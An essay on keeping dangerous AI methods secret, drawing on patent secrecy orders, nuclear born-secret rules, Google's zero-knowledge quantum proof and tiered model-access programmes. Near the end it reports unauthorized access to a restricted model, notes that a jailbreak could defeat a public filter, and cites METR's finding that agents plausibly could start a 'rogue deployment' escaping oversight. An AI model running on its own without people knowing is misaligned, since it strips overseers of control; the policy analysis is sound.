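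To test whether the orders kept inventions secret, Gross traced 1,143 new word stems from patent titles through the text of other patents and the books that Google has scanned. Before 1945, writers used the words from secret patents no more often than those from open ones. Use of the words from secret patents jumped in 1945 and stayed higher for at least ten years. In a shorter summary of the study, Gross gives "radar", "fission" and "penicillin" as examples.

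He takes this as evidence that the policy worked, but the patent orders weren't the only controls in place. Military classification and press censorship were also keeping many of the same subjects out of print, and the government relaxed these controls at about the same time. Counting words in books also doesn't measure espionage, and Soviet agents learned a great deal about the atomic bomb during those years.

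*Do Patents Enable Disclosure?* (2023), by Gaétan de Rassenfosse and colleagues, is the main study of orders issued under the 1951 Act. They matched secret patents with similar open ones and found that an invention kept secret for five years received about 45% fewer citations on average and did not make up the loss after the order ended. However, modern orders fall mostly on military technology, and some of those inventions might have attracted few civilian followers anyway. Gross's comparison of longer and shorter secrecy handles this problem better. Although their methods were quite different, both studies found that secrecy reduces later invention.

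### Would AI methods behave like wartime patents?

These studies may overstate how much a secrecy order would harm an AI company. A wartime firm lost its patent and often its product, but a laboratory with the tenfold method could still train a cheaper model under an order and sell access to it without revealing the method. Since the laboratory would probably have kept the method secret anyway, the order would mainly affect laboratories that wanted to share, such as those bound by the consortium's charter.

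The studies also compare secret inventions with published ones. If a developer would otherwise have kept a method as a trade secret, an order deprives other researchers of much less, because they would not have learned of the method anyway. If the developer would have published it, the loss could be greater than in the 1940s because AI advances so quickly. A gap of three or four years would cover several generations of models. Other laboratories might find the method themselves in that time, which would reduce both the loss from secrecy and its value as containment.

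The evidence that secrecy orders work is even harder to apply to AI. Many wartime secrets concerned equipment and materials that a rival needed factories to copy, and most of the people who knew them worked for a country at war. AI researchers change employers, talk to colleagues abroad and may be able to explain an important method in a few sentences. Even if the wartime orders succeeded completely, that would offer little assurance that an order could contain such a method.

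### Inventions that people must report

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 requires anyone who makes an invention useful for producing or using atomic energy, or special nuclear material such as plutonium, to send the government a complete description. Inventors must do this, or file a patent application, within 180 days of finishing the invention or realising that it has such a use, whichever is later. *Legislative Implementation of Flexibilities*, from the United Nations intellectual property agency WIPO, lists these provisions and the Invention Secrecy Act as security exceptions to American patent law.

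The nuclear rules on secrecy are stronger too. An invention secrecy order takes effect only when officials issue it, but "restricted data", the category Congress created in 1946 for information about atomic weapons and materials, needs no order. By the government's reading, such information is secret from the moment it exists until officials release it, even if a private citizen works it out at home from public sources. People call this doctrine "born secret".

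A similar law for AI would close the main gap in the Invention Secrecy Act. The laboratory would have to report the tenfold method whether or not it wanted a patent, and the researcher's notes would be secret before the security officer saw them. The deadline would have to be much shorter than 180 days, because at the fastest pace given in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the field's efficiency would improve about 2.4 times in that period.

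The harder problem, as with biology's rules, is deciding what the law covers. A law that covered every attempt to make AI training cheaper would make much of the field's ordinary work secret. If it covered only very large savings, researchers might break it before they had measured how much their method saved. A precise description of dangerous methods would help covert projects, as a precise export-control entry would. A duty to report is easier to adapt than automatic secrecy because reporting a harmless method wastes only some of an official's time.

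### The cryptography orders of 1978

The government learned that secrecy orders were a poor fit for an open research field when it tried to use them on cryptography. In April 1978, the patent office issued two orders within about a week at the request of the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones. One covered an encryption device designed by George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee. The other covered the "Phasorphone", which a group of Seattle inventors led by Carl Nicolai had designed to scramble voices so that eavesdroppers could not follow a telephone call.

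Davida's university protested, and the government lifted his order in June. Nicolai's group took its case to the press and was free of its order by October. By then academics were publishing freely on cryptography, and two of them had described the basic idea of public-key encryption in 1976. The orders therefore silenced a few inventors while others in the field could keep talking, and they gave those inventors' work far more publicity than it would otherwise have had.

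The NSA's director, Bobby Inman, then sought an agreement with researchers. The American Council on Education, an association of universities, formed the Public Cryptography Study Group, which included academics and the NSA's general counsel. In 1981 the group recommended a trial of voluntary review, in which authors would send cryptography papers to the NSA before publishing them. The agency could ask for changes, explaining its reasons as far as secrecy allowed. If the author and the agency disagreed, a small advisory committee would give an opinion, but the author could still publish. Davida, a member of the group, dissented because he thought that even voluntary review would damage the field and that the NSA had not shown a need for it.

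Some researchers did submit papers, but the arrangement could not stop good cryptography from spreading, and public-key encryption now protects ordinary internet traffic. If the aim was containment, the arrangement worked poorly. It did let researchers learn of a danger they could not have seen for themselves, without the threat of prison. For the twenty laboratories, a review of this kind could catch honest mistakes, but it would do nothing about a member that was determined to publish or one that never intended to tell anyone.

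### Is a secrecy order censorship?

American courts are especially suspicious of prior restraint, where the government forbids speech in advance instead of punishing it afterwards. In the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from publishing a secret history of the Vietnam War. A secrecy order on a private inventor looks much like the restraint the Court rejected. The inventor may have had no contact with the government before applying for a patent, and no judge approves the order. The Federation of American Scientists (2018) calls orders on private inventors "constitutionally suspect". They made up 43 of the 85 new secrecy orders that year.

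No court has settled whether secrecy orders are constitutional. As of 2013, nobody seemed to have brought a constitutional challenge, according to the Federation of American Scientists. In 2014 Budimir and Desanka Damnjanovic, a married couple who had invented a defence against heat-seeking missiles, sued the Air Force over two secrecy orders, partly on free-speech grounds. A court dismissed only part of their case. The government then lifted the orders and paid them $63,000, so the case ended without a ruling on the constitutional question.

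The government can keep lifting secrecy orders whenever a case looks like a threat to its position, since an inventor who is free to speak may no longer have standing to challenge the order. Nestor would let inventors keep their claim after an order ends. That seems fair, because the inventors with the strongest cases may now be the least likely to get a ruling.

The government gave its fullest answer to the free-speech objection in 1979, in a case about restricted data. *The Progressive*, a political magazine, planned to print an article by Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had used unclassified sources, but the government asked a federal court to stop publication. It argued that Congress had expressly authorised such a ban, that the harm would be grave and irreversible, and that a bomb's technical details, unlike a history of the Vietnam War, were not needed for public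 debate about policy.

Judge Robert Warren agreed and temporarily banned the article. Other people then published similar information, the government dropped the case, and the magazine printed the article that November. The case shows that a judge may accept prior restraint when the danger is nuclear war, but that a ban achieves little when other people can work out the same secret.

A secrecy order stops inventors from talking about their own ideas as well as from getting a patent. In the system's defence, inventors apply for patents voluntarily and may claim compensation, but they rarely receive any. The government would also find it harder to show immediate harm from the tenfold method than from a bomb design, since someone would still have to train a dangerous model and then misuse it.

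A private consortium has more freedom than a government to impose secrecy, because the First Amendment restricts only the state. Its members could agree by contract to keep certain findings secret. A contract also strengthens the government's position. In 1980 the Supreme Court ruled against Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer who had published a book without submitting it for review as he had promised. The Court let the government take his profits, although the government had not claimed that the book contained classified information. A researcher who signs a similar promise before seeing the tenfold method would be in a much weaker position to object than one who invented it alone and then received a secrecy order.

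## Can a discovery be announced and still kept secret?

On 31 March 2026 Google announced a way to break a widely used kind of encryption with a quantum computer using far fewer resources than before. It published the resources the attack required and a mathematical proof that this figure was correct, but kept the method secret. Outsiders worked out the main idea in two months. If the method had stayed secret, the laboratory with the tenfold method could have warned everyone in the same way without revealing its own.

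### What Google announced

Elliptic-curve cryptography protects web traffic, software updates and most cryptocurrencies. Someone who could solve the mathematical problem behind it could calculate a person's private key from their public key and forge Bitcoin payments. Ordinary computers would take far too long. A large enough quantum computer could do it with an algorithm Peter Shor devised in 1994, but nobody has built one yet.

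Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* that the attack requires either 1,200 logical qubits and 90 million Toffoli gates, or 1,450 qubits and 70 million gates. Logical qubits are the machine's error-corrected memory, and Toffoli gates are the slow operations that largely determine the running time. The combined memory and time requirement was roughly a tenfold improvement on the best earlier work. Once a machine had done the part of the calculation that is the same for every key, it could find a key in about nine minutes. Bitcoin takes ten minutes on average to record a payment, so a thief might be able to redirect the money before then.

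*The French have the Quantum Circuits* (Gidney, 2026) describes how the improvement became a secret. Craig Gidney, a Google researcher, had found it about a year earlier and expected to publish it, as he had published similar work before, but this time he met objections. Some companies, especially hardware makers, may need years to replace their encryption, so if quantum computers arrive early, the details might help attackers more than defenders. But complete silence was risky too, because people who overestimate the resources an attack requires may put off protecting themselves.

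The proof was a compromise. In *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly*, Babbush and Neven (2026) said that Google had also engaged with the U.S. government, and they urged other research teams to disclose in the same way. According to EtherWorld's *Researchers Crack Google’s Hidden Shor Optimization*, Justin Drake of the Ethereum Foundation, a co-author of the paper, later called the compromise "academic censorship with ZK".

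### How the proof works

A zero-knowledge (ZK) proof convinces people that a statement is true without giving away anything else. In an example from Scientific American, someone shows that they know the solution to a sudoku without revealing any of it. Normally, the person checking the proof has to ask questions that the other person cannot predict. Google wanted a proof that anyone could check alone, so a computer program had to ask the questions.

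Google first committed to a particular circuit, the list of operations a quantum computer would carry out. It did this by publishing the circuit's hash, a short digital fingerprint that a different circuit would not match.

The program then tested the circuit on 9,024 inputs. Google could not pick easy inputs, because the program generated them from the circuit's own data, and any change to the circuit would produce a new and unpredictable set. A circuit that gave wrong answers on more than 1% of inputs would have at most a 0.99⁹⁰²⁴ chance of passing every test, or about one in 2¹³⁰. Shor's algorithm tolerates a few errors, so a circuit that is right 99% of the time is good enough.

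Finally, Google ran the program inside SP1, software that records every step of a computation and condenses the record into a short certificate. Anyone can use the certificate to check that the program ran as written and accepted a circuit with the published fingerprint.

The certificate covers only one step of the attack, the addition of two points on the curve. For that step, one of Google's two circuits needs at most 1,175 qubits and 2.7 million Toffoli gates, and the other needs at most 1,425 qubits and 2.1 million gates. The full attack repeats this step 28 times with a little extra work, using methods well known in the field. Google withheld the arrangement of the gates but acknowledged that the certificate revealed some general features of its design, all common in earlier work. The certificate relies on elliptic curves, so anyone with a quantum computer powerful enough for the attack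 could also forge one.

### A forged proof with better figures

On 17 April the security company Trail of Bits published a false proof that Google's own software accepted, and it didn't need a quantum computer to make it. Its *We beat Google's zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* describes a circuit with 1,164 qubits, half as many total operations as Google's and no Toffoli gates.

Keegan Ryan, who found the bugs, had made no quantum breakthrough. Google had switched off some safety checks in its program, presumably to save computing time. This let Ryan feed in instructions that acted as Toffoli gates but were not counted. A second bug let Ryan reset a qubit to zero at will, which a real quantum circuit cannot do. The circuit actually used almost six million Toffoli gates.

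Google repaired the program, and the forgery did not affect its scientific claims. A count of zero would have made any expert suspicious, but Ryan could have chosen almost any number, so a dishonest company could have forged a proof of a believable improvement it did not have. As Trail of Bits points out, such a proof moves trust from scientists to the people who write the software. Ryan found the bugs only because Google released a well-documented version of the checking program. A consortium that accepted such proofs should let outsiders attack the checker before relying on it.

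### How outsiders found the method

On 1 June André Schrottenloher, a researcher at the French institute Inria, released circuits that did the same job as Google's with about 1.5% more qubits and 6.5 to 10% fewer Toffoli gates. *Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms* (Schrottenloher, 2026) explains the design in full and comes with the code. The details differ, but Gidney confirmed that the key ideas were the same.

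The most important idea came from Google itself. The most resource-intensive part of the step is a multiplication, and Gidney's team had already published a compact way of doing it in a paper about a different quantum algorithm. The method runs Euclid's algorithm for finding common divisors, keeps only a compressed record of the choices made along the way, and later replays that record to complete the calculation with less memory. Ivezic (2026), in *Google’s Secret Quantum Circuits for Breaking ECC Reproduced and Improved*, dates the earlier paper to October 2025. Gidney writes that keeping one secret requires keeping another. He says the team knew anyone could combine its papers and did not expect the secret to last the year.

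The announcement showed Schrottenloher that a solution existed, confirmed the overall structure of the attack and gave him exact figures to aim for. The timing suggests that this helped, because the earlier paper had been public for about five months without anyone publishing this use of it, and he did so within two months of the announcement. But he already worked on closely related attacks, so he might have found the result anyway. Others were close too, including a Chinese team that released a related design within days of Google's announcement, probably too soon to be a response. By July the team had cut the memory to 835 qubits, but this required about 24 times as many Toffoli gates as Google's low-memory version (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2026, *Quantum Algorithm for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms with Space-Efficient Point Addition*).

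Google's figures also let outsiders infer how its circuit might be designed. Trail of Bits noted that designs of one well-known type use about 512 qubits to keep a single calculation reversible, so a circuit of that type as small as Google's would have to avoid this overhead. That narrows the search considerably, even though the proof revealed nothing about the gates.

The secret also drew more than a hundred people, working with AI agents, into a public contest to improve the same step, which *ECDSA.Fail* (Long, Pender and colleagues, 2026) describes. By 26 July they had brought the number of qubits multiplied by the number of Toffoli gates to less than half of Google's figure, although the contest's rules differ enough to make the comparison rough. One of their big advances came from adopting Schrottenloher's adaptation of the technique in Google's earlier paper. Drake also co-authored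 *ECDSA.Fail*.

Gidney now thinks such proofs are the wrong strategy and concludes that "we should just publish openly." In his view, announcing a secret attracts people to the problem, and merely knowing that a solution exists can be enough for them to find it. Criminals and spies also learn from the announcement whom to threaten.

He is convincing about this case, but it was a poor test of secrecy because the team had already published the main ingredient. A method with no related published work might stay secret longer. Still, two months of secrecy achieved very little, since Google itself doesn't aim to finish replacing its vulnerable encryption until 2029. The leak also did little harm, because nobody has a machine that can run the attack. A leak of the tenfold method would be more dangerous, because laboratories could use it at once and nobody could patch it. Announcing that method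 might attract fewer newcomers than Google's proof did, since thousands of people already look for efficiency gains in AI, but it could persuade rich laboratories to put far more computing power into the search.

### Anthropic's attack on HAWK

Anthropic published everything when its model Claude Mythos Preview found two new attacks on encryption. The more serious one targets HAWK, a candidate for an American standard for digital signatures that quantum computers could not forge. With occasional human guidance, the model needed about 60 hours and $100,000 of computing to find a weakness that expert reviewers had missed for two years. For one common version of HAWK, the attack reduces the work of recovering a key from 2¹⁵⁰ operations to at most 2¹⁰⁸, according to *AI Broke a NIST Candidate. Not Your Encryption* (2026). That is still far too many for anyone to carry out, but it leaves a much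 smaller security margin than the designers had promised.

Anthropic told HAWK's designers about its attack in June and gave advance copies of its research to the U.S. government and industry. On 28 July it released full papers on both attacks, with working code for the one on HAWK. Cryptographers could so read the argument instead of trusting a certificate, and one of them reported within hours that the HAWK result was correct.

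This was an easier decision than Google's because publication could hardly hurt anyone. Nobody yet relied on HAWK, and the second attack works only on a version of AES, the standard cipher, weakened from ten rounds to seven. The security officer's problem resembles the case where a model finds a practical attack on a system in use, and Anthropic leaves open what researchers should do then.

The private warning period lasted only a month or two, but it still overlapped with someone else's discovery. *AI Broke a NIST Candidate. Not Your Encryption* reports that a preprint dated 17 July described another attack on HAWK, found by GPT-5.6 with minimal human guidance. This attack was weaker than Anthropic's and used different mathematics, so it does not appear to have come from a leak. Anyone who delays publication while warning the people affected now has to assume that others are using models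 to look for the same flaw.

### How AI methods escape

An AI training method can leak in all the ways that Google's did, and in several others. A researcher who changes jobs can pass it on without taking any documents. If she remembers which of fifty experiments worked, she would save her new employer most of the search, and remembering which ones failed is useful too. Thieves can also take code or notes.

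Rivals can learn something from a finished model even if nobody talks. Its price and speed give them some idea of the size of a saving, much as Google's qubit count gave clues about the design. They can use distillation to copy some of the model's abilities, but not the cheaper way of training it. Supplying models as black boxes would therefore protect the tenfold method better than it would protect the models.

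Researchers also increasingly use AI systems owned by others. In September OpenAI announced that an internal model had proved that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can break down in finite time. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, had been doing closely related research with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. Buckmaster asked whether OpenAI had followed a direction it learned about from their work, and whether private material from its coding tool, Codex, had contributed. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that OpenAI denied looking at their data. The company could not rule out that anonymised data from their use of its products had helped improve its models, but called this unlikely. Sam Altman said the two approaches appeared different. A laboratory with a secret method would still be wise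 not to enter it into a competitor's chatbot.

The same episode shows how little information a well-funded rival may need. OpenAI began its effort on 1 September after hearing rumours that others had solved famous problems. It ran about 10,000 AI agents, spent millions of dollars and announced the proof a week later. The rumours gave OpenAI a motive and possibly a direction, but as far as is known they contained no part of the proof.

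Sometimes knowing the question is enough for another team to reach the same discovery. Scientific American's *Two research efforts gave AI the same open problem* describes how Ragavan, a doctoral student at MIT, and two professors in California separately asked GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra to solve a problem in quantum cryptography. Ragavan and one of the professors had heard the problem in a talk earlier that month. The two teams submitted their papers three hours and 18 minutes apart. If many laboratories give similar models the same obvious research questions, they will probably find many of the same training methods, and secrecy at any one laboratory will matter less.

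### How long does a lead last?

The best measurements compare closed models with open-weight ones, whose weights anyone can download. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the best open models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months between January and June 2026, slightly more than in October 2025. The gap is wider for hacking. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put it at six to seven months in October, and Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports a British government estimate of four to seven months.

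*How far behind are open models?* found that open models lagged by four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. The private figure is probably more accurate, since developers can train their models for tests they have seen.

All these figures measure lags in capability, which can differ greatly from lags in knowledge. A follower may match a model through distillation, more chips or a different idea, and never learn how the leader did it. Or it may know the method from the first day and still need half a year to gather the data and train a model. The figures also measure the lag from the date a company releases its model, although the company may have been using the method internally for months by then.

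The averages come from a period of fairly steady progress, so they are a poor guide to a sudden jump. If efficiency normally improves threefold a year, a secret tenfold gain equals about two years of progress. Rivals who usually trail by four months would not catch up in four months unless they found the method or something equally good.

Google's circuits are one of the few cases where we can directly measure how long a method itself stayed secret. About ten months passed between Gidney's discovery and the announcement, and another two before Schrottenloher published. That fits the estimate by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues that rediscovery takes from weeks to years. The two cryptography teams needed only hours, but they had started from the same question at about the same time. We can't calculate an average from these cases, because we hear about secrets only after someone finds them.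 If a company had kept a training method hidden for three years, we wouldn't know to count it.

### Which claims about AI could a laboratory prove?

Google's problem suited a zero-knowledge proof unusually well because a short program could test the circuit, a correct answer was easy to recognise, and an ordinary computer could do all the work. Some claims about AI have these features, but the most important claim about the tenfold method does not.

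| Claim | Could a laboratory prove it without disclosing the secret? |
|---|---|
| "We have a proof of this theorem" | Yes, if a program can check the proof |
| "We have found a flaw in this software" | Often, if a program can confirm that the attack works |
| "Our hidden model gets this score on this test" | In principle, but it is slow for large models and long tasks |
| "We trained this model with a tenth of the usual compute" | Not at full scale today |
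| "Our model cannot do this" or "we have no other copy" | No |

To prove a test score, a laboratory would commit to its model's weights by publishing their hash, and a program would then choose the questions. The questions must be new as well as unpredictable, or the laboratory could have trained the model on the answers. The laboratory would then have to prove that these weights produced each response.

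That last part is still slow. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* cites a preprint in which the proof for Llama-3 8B, a small model by current standards, took 150 seconds per token, or fragment of a word, on one processor core. At that rate, a 1,000-token answer would take almost 42 hours. The company Attestable said in August that it had made such proofs practical. Its early version handled up to about 16,000 tokens at a time and required rounding some of the model's arithmetic to whole numbers. That limit might be enough for short science questions, but a model may need to work through far more text to break into a network.

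To prove the tenfold saving, the laboratory would have to prove an entire training run. Google's program simulated up to 17 million operations on each of 9,024 inputs, or about 150 billion in total. Proving a training run of 10²⁵ operations would take some 65 trillion times as much work, even if each operation were equally easy to prove. The laboratory could prove a tiny run instead, but the saving might not carry over to a large one.

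Even a proof of the full run could show only that the laboratory carried out a particular computation, not that it did nothing else beforehand. If the training data contained the outputs of a much larger model, for instance, the proof would be correct, but the claim of a tenfold saving would be misleading because it left out the training of that larger model. No certificate can rule out a second copy of the weights or an undeclared data centre, so somebody has to inspect the laboratory.

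## How can dangerous knowledge be shared with only some people?

An inspector who visits a laboratory to check its claims will probably learn some of its secrets, as will an official who reads a report on a dangerous model. Both have good reasons to know these secrets, but either could leak them.

If each of n people independently has a probability q of leaking a secret in a given year, the chance that at least one of them leaks it is 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ. If q is one in a thousand, a figure chosen only for illustration, the chance is about 2% for 20 people, 18% for 200 and 86% for 2,000. A leak becomes more likely than not at around 700 people. Keeping the secret for longer has the same effect as telling more people, so 20 people who must keep it for ten years are as risky as 200 who must keep it for one. If vetting cut the rate to one in ten thousand, 2,000 people would be no riskier than 200 at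 the original rate.

The formula fails when leaks have a common cause. A shared server or contractor can expose a secret however few people know it. If such a breach has a 5% chance each year, the risk for 20 people rises from 2% to 7%, while the risk for 2,000 barely changes, so a small group is less safe than the formula implies.

The formula can also overstate the chance of a leak when people's risks are linked. Suppose nobody leaks in nine years out of ten, but in the tenth, perhaps a year of mass lay-offs, each person has a 1% chance of leaking. The average rate is still one in a thousand, yet 2,000 people would keep the secret in nine years out of ten. There is little public evidence on which pattern fits AI laboratories, so the formula is more useful for comparing two arrangements than for predicting the outcome of either.

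### A coordinator for dangerous findings

One way to limit how many people learn dangerous knowledge is to route every report through a single body. O'Brien, Ee and colleagues (2024) interviewed 66 experts and set out the fullest plan for this in *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*. The plan is loosely modelled on how researchers report software flaws, and it gives people three roles.

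A developer, outside evaluator, independent researcher or government tester discovers that a model can do something dangerous. This finder tells a coordinator, which sorts the reports and passes the serious ones to defenders, the people who can reduce the harm. Defenders might be the agencies that protect power grids if the capability is hacking, or the companies that make DNA to order if it is biological. The public hears later, after the defenders have had as much time as possible.

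O'Brien and colleagues illustrate this with a hypothetical case. Partway through training, a company finds that its model can break into critical infrastructure, and it tells the coordinator. The coordinator alerts CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, which repeats the test and warns the National Security Council. The company tightens its security. Federal agencies then use the model to find and patch the weak points. A year later, a hostile state builds a similar model and attacks, but the attack has very little effect.

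The good outcome depends on defenders having that year. They have time only while attackers don't know about the capability or can't get a model that has it. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic expected many rivals to have models as good at hacking as its own within 6 to 12 months. A year is the optimistic end of that range, so the patching would have to start almost immediately.

The coordinator also needs a clear definition of what companies should report. Many of the experts complained that existing definitions of dangerous capabilities were too vague. Companies that fear punishment for failing to report may report everything and overwhelm the coordinator. Others may hold back because they are unsure whether the law would protect them if they reported. The plan built on reporting duties in a 2023 executive order that is no longer in force, so a coordinator today would need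 a new legal basis.

For the twenty laboratories, the plan would work for the news that a model can break into networks. It would help much less with the tenfold method itself. Defenders don't need the method, so the coordinator would have no reason to pass it on and might not even have to receive it.

### A channel that runs in both directions

When a case like the invented one arose in 2026, there was no official coordinator. Rebecca Hersman, a former director of the Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency, describes the result as a "pickup game" in which the government and Anthropic made up the rules as they went. *Before the Next Mythos Moment* (Hersman, 2026) proposes a permanent AI Threat Fusion Center, which would start with biological threats.

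The main difference from the 2024 plan is that the government would also share secrets with the companies. A developer can test whether its model explains how to grow a pathogen, but it doesn't know which groups are trying to do so or where they get stuck. Intelligence agencies may know this but be unable to tell the developer. At the centre, a small core of experts with security clearances would see secrets from both the companies and the government. Other people could receive a one-time briefing on a particular secret. The centre would also use "tear lines", which mark off a less sensitive version of a report for wider circulation, and it would lower the classification of documents over time.

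This is a sensible way to keep both n and q small, but many of the engineers who have to act on a warning would never learn the reason for it. The cleared staff would all be US citizens, and Hersman considers it unrealistic to spread the most sensitive material through companies that employ many foreigners. She would let allies join later through a network of similar bodies, perhaps beginning with Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, so the French and Indian laboratories in the consortium would have to wait.

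Companies would supply suspicious prompts, test results and signs of foreign spying. They would not have to hand over proprietary information, including the tenfold method. In return, they would get some legal protection, and a firewall would prevent officials from using what they shared to punish them.

The firewall is the part most open to dispute. Companies have reason to keep quiet without it, especially after the export order of June 2026, but it could also prevent the government from acting when it learns that a developer is about to release a dangerous model. Separate reporting duties, like those in California, would reduce this problem because a regulator could act on what companies had to tell it anyway. But that works only if those duties cover the danger, and the Hugging Face intrusion suggests that they often don't.

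### Letting defenders use a dangerous model

In April 2026 Anthropic judged Claude Mythos Preview too good at finding software flaws for general release and, without waiting for a coordinator, offered it to a group of defenders first. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* names eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. In June the company added about 150 more in over 15 countries, each of which had to meet Anthropic's security requirements. For most partners, Anthropic estimated that a major attack on their software could affect more than 100 million people.

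Anthropic let these partners use a model, and use is much easier to control than knowledge. They could send it questions without seeing its weights or learning how Anthropic had trained it, and Anthropic could cut them off. In the first two months they found more than 10,000 serious flaws, so the early access helped. Anthropic reported that checking and repairing the flaws had become the bottleneck, which limits what any head start can achieve.

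The best-known failure came on the first day, when a small group from a private Discord channel got into Mythos Preview by guessing its web address, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model*. Fortune (2026), drawing on a Bloomberg report, explains that one member worked for an Anthropic contractor and that the group knew something of Anthropic's habits from an earlier breach at Mercor, a start-up that helps to train AI models. The group had been using the model ever since, though not for attacks, and still had access in late April. Anthropic said it was investigating and had found no effect on its core systems.

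None of the vetted partners seems to have been at fault. Applying the leak formula to a programme like this therefore means counting the contractors as well as the people on the list. A leak at one company also made the next one easier, which violates the assumption that leaks are independent. An owner can withdraw access to a model, but only after noticing the intruder.

Anthropic has since moved from a hand-picked list to published tiers. Since October 2026, Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) has offered three.

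| Tier | Work it allows | Who may apply | Users per organisation | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, confirming flaws | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised break-in tests, writing attack code | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems, such as power grids | Organisations | 25 | None |

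An individual who wants Defense Access needs a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. For Red Team Access, an organisation must run background checks, control its own devices and show evidence of real testing work, such as professional certificates or a redacted report. The US government helps review every application for the highest tier. Some uses, including extortion and the mass destruction of data, remain prohibited for everyone.

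The caps apply to each organisation, but the rules don't limit how many organisations may join. If 200 organisations filled 75 seats each, there would be 15,000 users. If each user had a one-in-a-thousand chance of abusing their access in a given year, some abuse would be practically certain. The programme relies on catching it, and Anthropic normally keeps users' data for 30 days to look for misuse.

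Everyone else can use the same underlying model as Fable 5.2, which Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* explains has safeguards that block or limit risky work in cybersecurity and biology. Since a software filter separates the public from the vetted users, a jailbreak that defeats it would give anyone the access that vetted users had to apply for.

OpenAI's scheme works in much the same way. *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) shows how three levels of access handle one published software flaw. The ordinary model refuses to write code that exploits the flaw. A verified defender gets the code, but the model won't run it against a live system. GPT-5.5-Cyber, which only a few specialists may use, will also run it. OpenAI aimed to make this last version more permissive, not much more capable. According to *OpenAI Scales Verified Access to GPT-5.4-Cyber for Defenders*,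 the April expansion covered thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams.

A more restrictive option is to share only the results. In August, Anthropic began letting business customers scan their own code with Mythos 5 (*Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, 2026). Customers receive a list of flaws and suggested repairs but cannot ask the model for an attack. A criminal could still scan stolen code and learn where it is weak. Even so, sharing only results reaches many more defenders for a given amount of risk, and it would suit any finding whose benefits can be delivered as a finished product.

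### Sharing biological data and tools

Some recipients need the dangerous information itself. Companies that make DNA to order screen each request for sequences from toxins and pathogens. In 2025, Microsoft researchers published a study in *Science* on whether AI design tools could disguise such sequences well enough to get past the screening. The people who run the screening need the details to fix it, but someone trying to order a toxin could use them to practise evading it.

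The team therefore published the paper and held back some of its data and tools. According to *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026), the Geneva-based International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS) worked with Microsoft on tiered access to the withheld part. The American government attempted something similar with the H5N1 papers but could not arrange it in time. Microsoft's task must have been easier because it had a specialist body to work with from the start, and probably also because few people need the material. *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues, 2026) returned to the subject, and its thirteen authors included staff of Microsoft, IBBIS and two large DNA manufacturers.

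There seems to be no public figure for how many researchers have gained access, and no public report of a leak. The lack of reported leaks is mildly encouraging, but the arrangement is only about a year old, and someone who quietly passed on a file might never be caught.

Carter and Butchello propose a more general scheme for AI tools in biology. They sort tools into four levels of risk and would fully release only those at the lowest level. For the rest, the checks on a user depend on the risk and on what the user receives. A scientist who sends questions to a model on the developer's server would face lighter checks than one who downloads it, because the developer can monitor how the model is used on its server but has no control over a downloaded copy.

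They also distinguish between a model's code, training data and weights. Someone with the code and data can rebuild the model, given enough computing power. A developer can therefore publish both and still limit access, as long as training costs too much for most people. The tenfold method would undermine this protection. Laboratories with a tenth of the computing power previously needed could rebuild models whose code and data had been safe to publish, and developers could not take the files back. Each tool's risk level therefore needs a review whenever training gets much cheaper.

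### What outside evaluators may see

Evaluators who test a model for dangerous abilities need more access to it than customers do, but no standard sets how much. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) defines three levels. At AL1, evaluators can only question the model and read its answers, and they learn little about how it works. At AL2, they also see some of its internal workings, such as the probability it gives to each possible next word, and get substantial information about the model. At AL3, they have full access to the internals, may retrain the model, and receive comprehensive information about it. AL1 might be enough for a minor update, while a sudden leap in capability would call for AL3.

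Companies vet evaluators mostly through contracts. They can have evaluators sign non-disclosure agreements, give them accounts that expire, or make them read documents in a guarded room. The dangers grow as evaluators get more access. A skilled evaluator who can see a model's word probabilities may be able to work out its size and design. An evaluator who works for several companies may also unintentionally carry ideas between them.

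But the known failures mostly involve too little access. Apollo Research and Britain's AI Security Institute had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. Charnock and colleagues think companies could solve most of the security problems with methods other industries already use. That seems right for weights and test records, but less so for a method an evaluator could remember.

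### What need to know cost METR

The evaluation group METR has described what it is like to work under such secrecy. For the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR staff used the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and read unpublished information, to study whether AI agents inside those companies might escape human control. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), they concluded that the agents plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run on their own without people knowing.

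The companies could redact what they had shared. This took months, and until they finished, only a tiny group at METR could see and discuss all the evidence. In one exercise, a single METR employee tested a company's defences from the inside. Planned Obsolescence reports that for three weeks this person had to hide how the test was going in meetings with a manager. Lawyers and press officers also reviewed the companies' written answers first.

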